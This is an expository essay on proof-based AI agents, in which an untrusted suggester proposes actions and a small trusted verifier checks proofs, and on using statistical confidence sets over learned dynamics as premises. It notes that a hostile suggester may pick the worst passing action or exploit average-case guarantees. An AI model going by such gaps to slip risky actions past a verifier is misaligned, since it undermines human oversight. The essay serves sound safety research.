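# Confidence bounds on learned dynamics as premises in proofs about actions

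## What must an agent that acts only on proofs assume about the world?

A proof-based agent is a proposed kind of AI system that takes an action only after a small, trusted program has checked a mathematical proof that the action is acceptable. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of software and hardware instead of only testing for them. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a short program can easily check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A designer can therefore use a powerful system that nobody fully trusts to find the proofs, while keeping the trusted checker small enough to inspect.

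To prove that opening a valve will not flood a basement, an agent needs a premise about how the valve and pipes behave. A premise is a statement that a proof uses without proving it, and logic alone cannot supply this one. Designers of proof-based agents have usually written premises about the world by hand. A statistical algorithm can instead compute a set of possible models of the world from recorded observations, using a method that captures the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number, such as 0.05, that the designer picks in advance. Whether such a set can replace a handwritten premise depends on what the premise has to do in the proof.

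### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple version of the design, called the suggester-verifier architecture. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, each from a finite list. The action may include rewriting the agent's own program, so a single choice can have lasting effects. The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is always between 0 and 1.

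When an observation arrives, the agent hands it to the suggester, the capable but untrusted component. The suggester returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof of one particular statement:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

This is the target theorem. Here, fallback(o) is the action that a fixed default policy prescribes after observation o. The proof must use the rules of a theory chosen in advance, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the verifier finds that every step is valid, the agent takes action a. If the suggester returned an error or the proof contains a flaw, the agent takes the fallback action. The paper gives "do nothing" as an example of a fallback because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

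If the theory's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. When it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. It takes any other action only if the theory proves that the action's expected utility is at least the fallback's, and this inequality holds because the theorems are true.

The argument doesn't assume that the suggester is competent or well-intentioned. A useless suggester leaves the agent running its default forever, and a hostile one can at worst pick the least attractive action that passes. But the guarantee covers only the average outcome, so an action with a small chance of disaster can pass if its other outcomes are good enough. The guarantee also offers little reassurance if the default is bad.

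The guarantee also rests on the clause "if the theorems of the theory are true". Fallenstein and Soares spend most of their paper on this clause because it causes a problem when the agent wants to replace itself with a successor of the same design. The agent must then prove that whatever its successor proves is true, but results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself. The guarantee has a second condition, which concerns the world rather than logic, and their formalism assumes that it holds.

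### Where the world enters

The stipulation is in the function EU, which Fallenstein and Soares say holds "essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". They assume only that the agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory, not that anyone ever calculates its value for a particular observation and action. Someone must therefore have already written a formula that specifies what follows each action, how probable it is, and how good the result is.

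The target theorem is about that formula. If the formula describes a car whose brakes work, a suggester can prove that pressing the pedal is better than coasting, and the verifier will correctly accept the proof as valid even in a car whose brakes have failed. Trust in ZFC protects the agent against bad mathematics, but not against a definition that fits some other world. Since a definition cannot, strictly speaking, be false, the error is in the unwritten claim that the defined function matches the expected utility of actions in the world where the agent operates. The whole guarantee depends on that claim.

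Fallenstein and Soares make some of these assumptions explicit when they work through a self-modification in detail. Their proof requires a probability distribution over what the agent will observe next, including a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and the agent no longer behaves like something that observes and then chooses. It also requires that the action installs the intended successor and that the successor's fallback is no worse than the old one. They label these as assumptions about the environment and take them to be provable from the outset. That is reasonable in a paper about self-reference, but an agent in actual use would need a source for those facts.

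### Worlds written by hand

One option is to choose a world simple enough to write down in full, such as MIRI's *Botworld*. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under fixed rules. Its robots run programs and can build, inspect, destroy or reprogram one another. MIRI designed it as a concrete setting for comparing theories of agency, and *Exploring Botworld* describes its intended use as complex agents playing simple games.

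*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) reports on an attempt to build a suggester-verifier agent in Botworld, a cellular automaton. The agent was to modify itself into a provably safe agent of the same architecture, where "safe" might mean that a certain robot survives. The premise about the world is exact, because the automaton's rules define the world, but it is still bulky. The suggester's proof has to contain an internal copy of Botworld, a definition of the utility function over Botworld games, and the machinery for trusting a successor, all inside another copy of the proof checker's logic. As the number of such definitions grew, the software library that handled them slowed down more than proportionally.

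By early 2017 the project had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a correctness proof. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that finishing would take four person-years, in addition to the more than 25 already put into the underlying tools. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed Kumar, who called the proof a massive undertaking and described the gains as infrastructure and a better sense of what a prototype would require. Much of the effort went into self-reference, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much work a world model alone would take. But it does show how much formal work remained even for a toy world whose rules were fully known.

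Proving has since become easier, and the design has returned with language models as the suggesters. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, Amin (2026) describes a pattern with three parts: a system open to modification, a small trusted gate, and a proposer that must supply whatever evidence the gate requires. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. In the worked example, the system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, each of which can alter the rules of the one below. The gate admits a change only with a proof checked by the trusted kernel of the proof assistant Lean. It accepts a change that gives a meaning to a number in the position of a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while leaving ordinary sums as they were. It rejects a change that would double every numerical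 result, because no proof exists that this preserves existing behaviour. As in Botworld, the proofs concern an object with exact rules, in this case an interpreter, and use no premise about an outside world.

An agent that steers a vehicle or doses a patient has no such rulebook. For such settings, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of systems that combine a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect everything the specification mentions. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give, from a trained black-box simulator near the bottom, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt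 that hand-written models will suffice for economies, ecosystems or human users. They expect machine learning to produce those models, though they warn that many learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

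The largest test of the proposal has changed direction. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA later dropped the strand that was to train specialised AI for the job because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that most of the needed abilities would probably arrive anyway. In the revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves £18 million from that strand into general tools for modelling and proof, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still includes world models, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists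 teams working on languages for writing them, along with specifications and proof certificates. A program's behaviour follows largely from its code and the definition of its language, but a power grid's does not, so starting with software postpones the harder modelling. Ammann also expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. If so, the source of the premises will matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

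### A set in place of a single model

A premise about the world need not single out one model. The clearest precedent is the Gödel machine, which predates the suggester-verifier design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite brings higher utility than carrying on unchanged. A relaxed version accepts rewrites that are provably no worse, the same "at least as good" comparison as in the target theorem above. Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to keep running as it is.

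The Gödel machine starts with an explicit list of axioms. Some describe its hardware, rewards, goal or initial memory contents. Others restrict how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, and Schmidhuber allows these to be strong or weak. A strong axiom can state that the environment evolves in a fully predictable way that the designer knows in advance. A weaker one can state that the interface is Markovian, meaning here that the current input always identifies the current state of the environment. An even weaker one can state only that the environment's responses follow some unknown probability distribution μ from a given set M.

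Useful proofs remain possible under the weak version. Schmidhuber gives a sample theorem that for every μ in M, whenever certain bits of memory and input have certain values, there is a moment within the next 15,597 steps at which a particular input has a probability above 0.998. The proof establishes this for each member of M, so the axiom that the true μ is in M is enough to apply the conclusion without identifying μ. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same device for human behaviour, which they doubt any readable model can predict accurately. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

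How much an agent can prove depends on the size of the set M. Schmidhuber mentions that M might contain every computable distribution. Almost any action ends badly under some member of a set that large, so few comparisons with a fallback will hold for every member. A smaller set lets the agent prove more but is more likely to leave out the true distribution μ. Schmidhuber's M reflects what is known about the environment when the designer writes the axioms, but an algorithm could also compute M from data, and the premise "μ is in M" would have the same logical form.

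### What a learned set would look like

In a simple example, a houseplant's soil is dry, moist or soggy each morning, and its owner either waters it or leaves it alone. A moist day is worth 1, a dry day 0.5 and a soggy day 0. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and rewards in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The table of those probabilities is called the transition model, or the dynamics. The owner knows all of the probabilities except those for watering dry soil, which is moist the next day with probability p and soggy otherwise.

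The owner has watered dry soil 50 times and found it moist the next day 40 times. The natural estimate of p is 0.8, but a proof that treated 0.8 as exact would rely on a number that is almost certainly a little off. With δ at 0.05, a standard probability inequality gives a range from about 0.61 to 0.99. The transition models whose unknown entry lies in that range form a confidence set. Its coverage is the probability that a set computed this way contains the true model, taken over all the records of 50 waterings that the owner might have collected. Here it is at least 95%. Coverage describes the method and does not establish whether this particular set contains the true model.

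The 95% depends on several assumptions. One is that the 50 outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each watering has the same p and is unaffected by the others. This would fail if half the record came from winter and half from summer. Another assumption is realizability, which means that the true dynamics are among the models under consideration. If the result also depends on whether a flatmate has been watering the plant, no table with only soil and watering is the true one, and the range for p doesn't describe a real quantity.

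If we grant both assumptions, the set can serve as a premise in a proof. Leaving dry soil alone keeps it dry, which has a value of 0.5 the next day, while watering has an expected value of p. Since p is above 0.5 in every model in the set, a suggester can prove that watering is at least as good as the fallback of leaving the plant alone, provided that the true model is in the set. With 8 successes in 10 waterings, the estimate would still be 0.8, but the range would extend down to about 0.37, so the proof would fail and the agent would leave the plant alone.

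The proviso cannot itself be a theorem. Schmidhuber gives the Gödel machine an instruction that turns the current contents of a stretch of memory into a theorem stating that those bits had those values at that time, so a proof can use "40 of the 50 waterings succeeded" as a fact. But 40 successes in 50 are possible, however improbable, under any p strictly between 0 and 1, so deduction from the record excludes only p = 0 and p = 1. Probability theory can also prove, in steps a verifier could check line by line, that whatever the true p is, the method computes a range containing it with probability at least 0.95, but it does not follow that p lies between 0.61 and 0.99.

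Let m be the true transition model, D the random dataset, d the dataset actually recorded, and C the rule that turns a dataset into a confidence set. Assuming i.i.d. sampling and realizability, an agent can prove that C(D) contains m with probability at least 1 − δ. But to prove the target theorem, it needs the statement that C(d) contains m, with no probability attached. May the verifier accept that statement as a premise even though it will sometimes be false?

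## How do counted transitions become a set of possible models?

The houseplant example had one unknown probability. A useful transition model usually has dozens or thousands, and the agent's choices determine how much data it has on each. It helps to know how the rule C works for a whole table of probabilities, and how large the resulting sets are, before asking whether a verifier may accept "C(d) contains m" as a premise.

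Suppose the plant's owner now grades the soil on a five-point scale from parched to soggy. With S = 5 states and A = 2 actions, watering and leaving the plant alone, there are SA = 10 state-action pairs. Each pair has a probability distribution over the next morning's five states, so the table of probabilities has 50 entries. The owner wants a set of tables that contains the true one with probability at least 0.99, so δ = 0.01.

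### From counts to a set

The owner starts by counting. For each state s and action a, let N(s, a) be the number of times the owner took action a in state s, and let N(s, a, s′) be the number of those occasions on which state s′ came next. The empirical frequency

p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

is the natural estimate of the true probability p(s′ | s, a).

The L1 distance, written ‖p̂ − p‖₁, is a common measure of how far the five frequencies for a pair are from the five true probabilities. It is the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 2. A distance of 0.1 means that the estimate puts 0.05 of the probability on the wrong states.

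Weissman and four co-authors published the usual bound on this distance in 2003. For n independent outcomes of the same state-action pair,

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ r) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nr²/2)

The factor 2^S − 2 comes from counting groups of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also produced the range for p in the earlier example, the observed frequency of any given group, such as "wet or soggy", exceeds its true probability by r/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nr²/2). If the L1 distance is r or more, the states whose observed frequencies are too high form a group with an excess that large. Five states form 32 groups, but the observed frequency always equals the true probability for the empty group and the group of all five, which leaves 30. The chance that at least one of the 30 has such an excess is at most the sum of their separate chances.

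That last step uses the union bound, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. The owner uses it again to combine the ten pairs. If each pair has a failure probability of at most δ/10 = 0.001, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.01. Setting 30 · exp(−nr²/2) equal to 0.001 gives a radius of r = √(2 ln(30,000)/n). A radius of 0.1 then requires about 2,062 observations of each pair, or 20,620 in total, which would take 56 years with one plant and one observation each morning.

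The confidence set contains every transition table whose ten distributions all lie within 0.1 of the observed frequencies. As a premise, it is ten inequalities. A verifier can compute them from the observation log with a short program, so it doesn't need to trust the suggester for them.

Under the formula, increasing confidence takes much less additional data than increasing precision. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement from 2,062 observations per pair to about 3,900. Halving the radius to 0.05 instead raises it to about 8,250. A designer worried about false premises can therefore make δ very small, provided that the assumptions behind the inequality hold.

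### Intervals for single transitions

A designer can compute a separate interval for each of the 50 probabilities instead of one distance per pair. Each outcome then counts as a success if it led to state s′ and as a failure otherwise. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes this as now the standard approach in the formal verification of systems with unknown probabilities. This approach divides δ equally among all the transitions. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, is one suitable way to compute the intervals.

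The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities. Suppose a transition has k successes in n trials and a failure allowance of γ. The upper end of the interval is the success probability p at which k or fewer successes have probability γ/2. The lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes have that probability. If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = n, the upper end is 1. For the earlier record of 40 successes in 50 waterings, with δ = 0.05, the method gives a range from 0.66 to 0.90, while Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.61 to 0.99.

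Computing these endpoints takes some numerical work, but checking them is simple. If the suggester proposes an upper endpoint u, the verifier can add up the probabilities of 0 through k successes for p = u and confirm that the total is at most γ/2.

Intervals improve most on L1 sets for events that the agent has never seen. A proof that an action rarely leads to a disaster depends on a low upper bound for the probability of such an event. Suppose that 2,062 waterings of moist soil never left it soggy the next day. The L1 set with radius 0.1 still includes models in which watering leaves the soil soggy 5% of the time. With δ = 0.01 divided among 50 transitions, the Clopper-Pearson interval caps that probability at about 0.45%.

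The L1 set can be the better premise when a theorem depends on many common outcomes at once. If each of the five next states had a frequency of 0.2, each interval would extend about 0.033 in either direction. Together, the intervals would allow about 0.066 of the probability to move from three states to the other two, while the L1 set would allow at most 0.05.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) measured the reduction in samples from using better intervals in statistical model checking, which estimates the properties of a system from simulated runs. The usual practice in that field was to divide δ equally among the transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. On a set of standard test models, switching to Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the required number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, with an average of 1.28. The Wilson score interval,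 an older approximation, did equally well after a correction that restores its coverage.

Meggendorfer and colleagues got a much larger reduction in samples by not allocating any of δ to transitions that did not need it. An action with only one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, because the probabilities sum to 1. Many other transitions have no effect on the property in question. If every route from some region of the model leads to the goal, for instance, the exact probabilities inside that region are irrelevant. With all their improvements combined, they matched the old method's precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples, and the reduction was more than tenfold on six of nine problems. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was on a model of a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses.

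If the designer of a proof-based agent knows which theorems it will need, they can likewise divide δ among only the estimates those theorems depend on. For example, a premise about watering dry soil doesn't require assigning any of δ to what happens to soggy soil. But the designer has to divide δ before seeing the outcomes, because the union bound does not cover shares assigned after looking at which estimates came out well.

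### When the agent decides what to count

The calculation of 2,062 observations assumed that the number was fixed in advance. An agent that learns while acting violates this assumption, because what it has seen affects what it tries next. Suppose the owner permanently stops watering parched soil the first time it turns soggy. If the record years later shows only one watering, that watering must have ended badly, even if watering goes well 99 times in 100. The outcomes in records with a count of one are therefore not a fair sample.

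UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose name stands for "upper confidence reinforcement learning", has a confidence set that allows for this. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for an agent that knows only the lists of states and actions and learns from one unbroken stream of experience. At time t, the set contains every MDP whose transition probabilities satisfy, for each pair,

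‖p(· | s, a) − p̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ √(14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N(s, a))

where log is the natural logarithm and N(s, a) counts as 1 if the agent has never tried the pair. A similar condition limits the average rewards, which UCRL2 also has to learn.

Because the agent's choices affect how often the pair is visited, Jaksch and colleagues apply the Weissman inequality to every count the pair could have reached by time t, from 1 to t − 1. Each possible count gets a failure probability of at most δ/(20·S·A·t⁷). By a union bound over all counts and pairs, including the rewards, the total failure probability at time t is less than δ/(15t⁶), whatever count the agent's choices have produced. The sum over all times is below δ, so with probability greater than 1 − δ the true MDP is in the set at every step. The rest of their analysis depends on this event, called the good event.

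UCRL2 works in episodes and recomputes the set only at the start of each one. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward that any model in the set allows. This optimism leads it to try actions with little data, whereas a proof that an action is acceptable has to cover the worst models in the set. UCRL2 follows the chosen policy until the visit count for some state-action pair has doubled since the episode began, and then starts a new episode. By time T there are at most SA · log₂(8T/SA) episodes, or no more than 140 in 20,620 steps for the five-state example. A proof-based agent on the same schedule would seldom have to replace its premises. On the good event, every set contains the true model, so old premises would stay true when new ones arrived.

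UCRL2's set is large. With 2,062 visits to each of the ten pairs, so that t is 20,620, the formula gives a radius of about 0.73 instead of 0.1. A set that large includes models in which more than a third of the probability is on the wrong next states. Only part of the increase is needed to allow for the agent's freedom to choose, as the table shows by comparing four ways of computing an L1 radius from the same counts.

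| Radius for the five-state example, δ = 0.01 | At 2,062 visits per pair | Visits per pair for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weissman inequality, one count fixed in advance | 0.100 | 2,062 |
| Weissman inequality, all counts covered once | 0.157 | about 5,500 |
| UCRL2, before simplification | 0.284 | about 19,700 |
| UCRL2, final formula | 0.735 | about 141,000 |

Most of the gap comes from simplifying the algebra. The derivation first produces a radius of √((2/N) · log(20·2^S·S·A·t⁷/δ)), which is 0.284 here. Jaksch and colleagues then replace the logarithm with the larger but simpler expression 7S · log(2At/δ). S now multiplies the whole logarithm instead of adding a modest separate term to it, and the radius grows to 0.735. This doesn't affect how their main result grows with time, but it would matter to an agent that needed a proof soon.

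Covering all counts and times increases the radius from 0.1 to 0.284, and this increase too is larger than a premise requires. The bound includes the seventh power of t because the performance guarantee has to hold for every time horizon at once, which forces late failures of the set to be extremely rare. For a premise, it is enough that the set never fails. Since the estimate for a pair changes only when its count does, the union bound can cover each count once and ignore time. If count n gets the share δ/(SA · n(n + 1)), the shares for each pair add up to δ/SA, and the radius at 2,062 visits is 0.157. By this fairer measure, allowing for the agent's freedom takes about 2.7 times as much data for the same radius.

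### Smaller sets from the same data

Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, observed that UCRL2 had remained mostly theoretical because, even in simple environments, it went through a long initial phase before it showed any learning. The radius helps explain this delay. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so a set with a larger radius excludes nothing. In the five-state example, with visits spread evenly, UCRL2's radius stays above 2 until the agent has tried each pair about 240 times.

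Their algorithm, UCRL3, replaces the L1 distance with an interval for each transition. It also uses time-uniform bounds, which hold at all sample sizes at once, in place of a plain union bound over counts. One of its conditions for a candidate probability q, given N visits and a frequency p̂, is

|p̂ − q| ≤ √(2q(1 − q)ℓ/N) + ℓ/(3N)

Here ℓ depends on δ and grows extremely slowly with N. The factor q(1 − q) is the variance of a single outcome. It is close to 0 when q is close to 0 or 1, so the interval is narrow for outcomes that almost never or almost always happen. A further condition, based on a different bound, tightens the interval for probabilities near one half.

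In the five-state example at 2,062 visits per pair, UCRL3's interval around a frequency of 0.5 extends about 0.057 in each direction. For a next state that the agent has never observed, UCRL3 allows a probability of at most about 0.025, whereas UCRL2 allows 0.37. The Clopper-Pearson limit is lower, at 0.0045, but it holds only if the number of visits is fixed in advance.

Bourel and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulations that included grid worlds with 20 and 55 states and a random MDP with 100 states. UCRL3 lost the least reward in all of them, and its initial phase was about a tenth as long as UCRL2's. They found that changes to both the sets and the planner contributed substantially to this improvement. The new planner ignores some improbable next states when it looks for an optimistic policy. A proof-based agent could use UCRL3's intervals without its planner.

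Knowledge of the environment's structure can shrink a set further. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, studied a processor with a queue of jobs. In each time step the queue grows by one job, shrinks by one or stays the same, so at most three next states are possible however long the queue is. Once the agent knows this, the factor S disappears from the radius. With 100 states, two actions and δ = 0.01, the Weissman inequality requires about 15,800 observations per pair for a radius of 0.1, but only about 2,300 if the agent knows each pair's three possible successors.

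Schnitzer and colleagues use a different kind of structure, where many transitions depend on a few shared quantities. In one test problem, a controller steers a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the unknown reliability of each channel and, in a known way, on the rover's position, so data from one position carry information about all the others. With 100,000 simulated runs and δ = 0.001, ordinary intervals bounded the best policy's chance of completing the mission only between 0 and 0.797. Schnitzer and colleagues then found which channel reliabilities fitted all the intervals at once, and trimmed each interval to the values those reliabilities allow. This narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515.

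These savings require additional premises. Somebody has to write down that the queue changes by at most one job, or how reception depends on position, and the agent's proofs then depend on those statements as well as on the counts. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the assumed structure is correct, the probability that no setting of the shared quantities fits all the intervals is at most δ. Finding no such setting is therefore evidence that the structure is wrong.

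A smaller set is also of little use if nobody can compute with it. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) narrows UCRL2's set by using the order in which the agent visited states as well as the counts. The algorithm's performance guarantee nearly matches the theoretical limit, but Bourel and colleagues note that it has no efficient implementation.

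### Guarantees about a lifetime of mistakes

The best-known theorems about these algorithms concern how well the algorithm performs over its lifetime, not confidence sets. A designer might be tempted to give a proof-based agent one of these theorems as its premise.

One family of theorems is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which its expected future reward is more than ε below the optimum is at most a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and a measure of how far ahead rewards matter. The approach grew out of two algorithms from 2002, E3 by Kearns and Singh and R-MAX by Brafman and Tennenholtz. Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis developed the idea of counting an algorithm's bad steps, and Strehl, Littman and others later proved such bounds for several more algorithms.

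The proofs rely on separating known state-action pairs from unknown ones. In R-MAX, a pair becomes known once the agent has tried it m times, where m is large enough to make the estimate accurate. Until then, the agent plans as if the pair led to the highest possible reward. If its plan keeps to known pairs, its model is accurate and its behaviour is close to optimal. Otherwise, the plan has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair and adding to its count. Each pair becomes known after m visits, so the number of steps on which the agent's behaviour is not close to optimal is limited.

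The idea of a known pair is useful by itself to a proof-based agent. If m is fixed in advance and the estimate uses only the first m outcomes, the simple form of the Weissman inequality applies even though the agent chooses its own actions. In the five-state example, the agent could treat a pair as unknown for its first 2,061 visits and then adopt a radius of 0.1. It would need no union bound over counts, but it would learn nothing from the pair until then and could never improve the estimate afterwards.

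The theorem about UCRL2 limits its regret, the difference between the reward an optimal policy would earn on average over T steps and the reward the algorithm actually collects. Regret is the usual measure of performance in reinforcement learning, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret satisfies

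regret after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

for every T greater than 1. D is the diameter of the MDP: the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Neither kind of theorem can replace a premise in the suggester-verifier design, because the target theorem is about one action after one observation. A limit on the total number of mistakes doesn't establish whether the next action is one of them. Jaksch and colleagues also bound the number of steps in episodes whose average regret exceeds ε. In the five-state example, with a diameter of 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows up to 19 billion such steps in the first trillion. That is less than 2%, but the theorem doesn't identify which steps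 they are.

The regret bound is also far too loose to be useful early in learning. With the same diameter, it exceeds T for roughly the first 135 million steps. Regret can never exceed T because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound adds no information during those steps. If some action leads to a state from which the agent cannot return, the diameter is infinite and the bound never applies.

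A more basic obstacle is that the theorems apply to agents that follow particular algorithms. The regret bound is for UCRL2, which picks the optimistic policy at the start of every episode. A suggester-verifier agent does not run UCRL2, so the bound does not apply to it.

The confidence set doesn't have this limitation. Jaksch and colleagues' proof that the set contains the true MDP uses only the facts that the outcomes for each pair are i.i.d. and that the number of visits by time t is less than t. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the result holds for an optimistic learner, a cautious one or a suggester with its own objective.

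The regret analysis has the structure that a proof-based agent needs. One part shows that the true MDP is outside the set only with small probability. Another part assumes that the true MDP is inside the set and derives the regret bound from that assumption, the rule for choosing policies, and a separate limit on how unlucky the agent's transitions can be. A proof-based agent can keep the assumption, drop the policy rule, and try to prove that a particular action is at least as good as its fallback.

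## How does a set of models yield a theorem about one action?

In the original design, the target theorem used a single function EU that someone had written down in advance. With a learned set, the expected utility of an action depends on which transition model M is the right one. Let EU_M(o, a) be the expected utility of action a after observation o, calculated with M. The suggester now has to prove this statement about the confidence set C(d):

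for every M in C(d), EU_M(o, a) ≥ EU_M(o, fallback(o))

This is the robust target theorem. It concerns a definite set of tables that a program has computed from the recorded data d, so the suggester can prove it without any statistical assumption. If the true model m is in C(d), the inequality holds for m, and the agent has the old target theorem for its actual environment. Otherwise, the proof the verifier accepted is still valid, but it is about models that don't describe the world.

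Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 plan with the most favourable model in the set, while the robust target theorem must hold in every model, including the least favourable. With only 8 successes in 10 waterings of dry soil, the proof-based agent had to leave the plant unwatered. An optimistic agent with the same data would water, because the range for the success probability extends to 1.

### The same model on both sides

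The robust target theorem evaluates the action and the fallback under the same M. A designer could ask for more, and require the action's worst case to be at least as good as the fallback's best case:

lowest EU_M(o, a) in C(d) ≥ highest EU_M(o, fallback(o)) in C(d)

This implies the robust target theorem, but the converse doesn't hold, because the worst model for the action may also be bad for the fallback.

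Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which the two tests disagree. An agent passes through a well-understood state and then a poorly understood one. A new policy earns 1 more than the existing policy in the first state. In the second, both policies do the same thing and earn 10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The new policy is worth 11 or −9 in total, and the existing one 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 under either model, but the separate test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst value, −9, with the existing policy's best, 10. The existing policy would fail the same test against itself, since −10 is less than 10.

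Using one model on both sides makes the computation harder. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the worst model for the comparison is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. The search is hard because a single table has to be bad for one policy and good for another. In the suggester-verifier design, the suggester does this search and the verifier only checks the result. But the hardness probably affects the proofs too. Unless the problem classes NP and coNP are the same, which most experts believe they are not, some true comparisons have no short proof, and the agent would use its fallback in those cases.

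The problem becomes easy if the agent knows exactly what happens under the fallback. The right-hand side is then a constant, and only the action's worst case matters. Petrik and colleagues based an approximate method on this by treating the estimates for the existing policy's actions as exact, since most data usually come from running that policy. In a simulated grid problem, averaged over 40 runs, this method improved on the existing policy more than the alternatives did when data were scarce. Planning as if all the estimates were exact sometimes did much worse than keeping the existing policy. A proof-based agent could use Petrik and colleagues' method only by adding the premise that the estimates for the existing policy's actions are exact, which would almost certainly be false.

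### The robust Bellman step

The worst case of a single policy is easier to compute, and researchers have studied it for decades using robust MDPs, which are MDPs whose transition probabilities can take any values in a given set. In an interval MDP, that set is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most. The widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve such games.

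The calculation works backwards from the end. Let v_k(s) be the robust value of a policy in state s with k steps left, meaning the lowest expected utility it has under any model in the set. If utility depends only on the final state, v_0 is that utility, and each earlier value comes from

v_k(s) = min over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · v_(k−1)(s′)

where a is the policy's action in s, and C(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the data allow for that pair. This is the robust Bellman step. An ordinary Bellman step has the same sum with a single known p and no minimum.

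For example, suppose the owner has watered dry soil 2,062 times. The next day the soil was dry 10% of the time, moist 70% and wet 20%, and it was never parched or soggy. Let dry soil be worth 0.6, moist 1, wet 0.7, parched 0.3 and soggy 0. With the observed frequencies, watering is worth 0.90. In the L1 set with radius 0.1, the worst model moves 0.05 of the probability from moist, the best state, to soggy, the worst, which lowers the value to 0.85. With the Clopper-Pearson intervals from the same data, the lowest value comes from setting every probability to its lower limit and then adding the remainder to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. The result is about 0.88. The intervals give the higher value because they allow only a small probability of soggy soil, which the owner has never seen.

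Minimizing separately for each state and action is valid if the set is rectangular, meaning that fixing the distribution for one state-action pair doesn't restrict the possible distributions for any other. The sets built from counts are rectangular because each inequality involves only one pair. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the robust value then satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equations, and that applying these equations repeatedly converges to it. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

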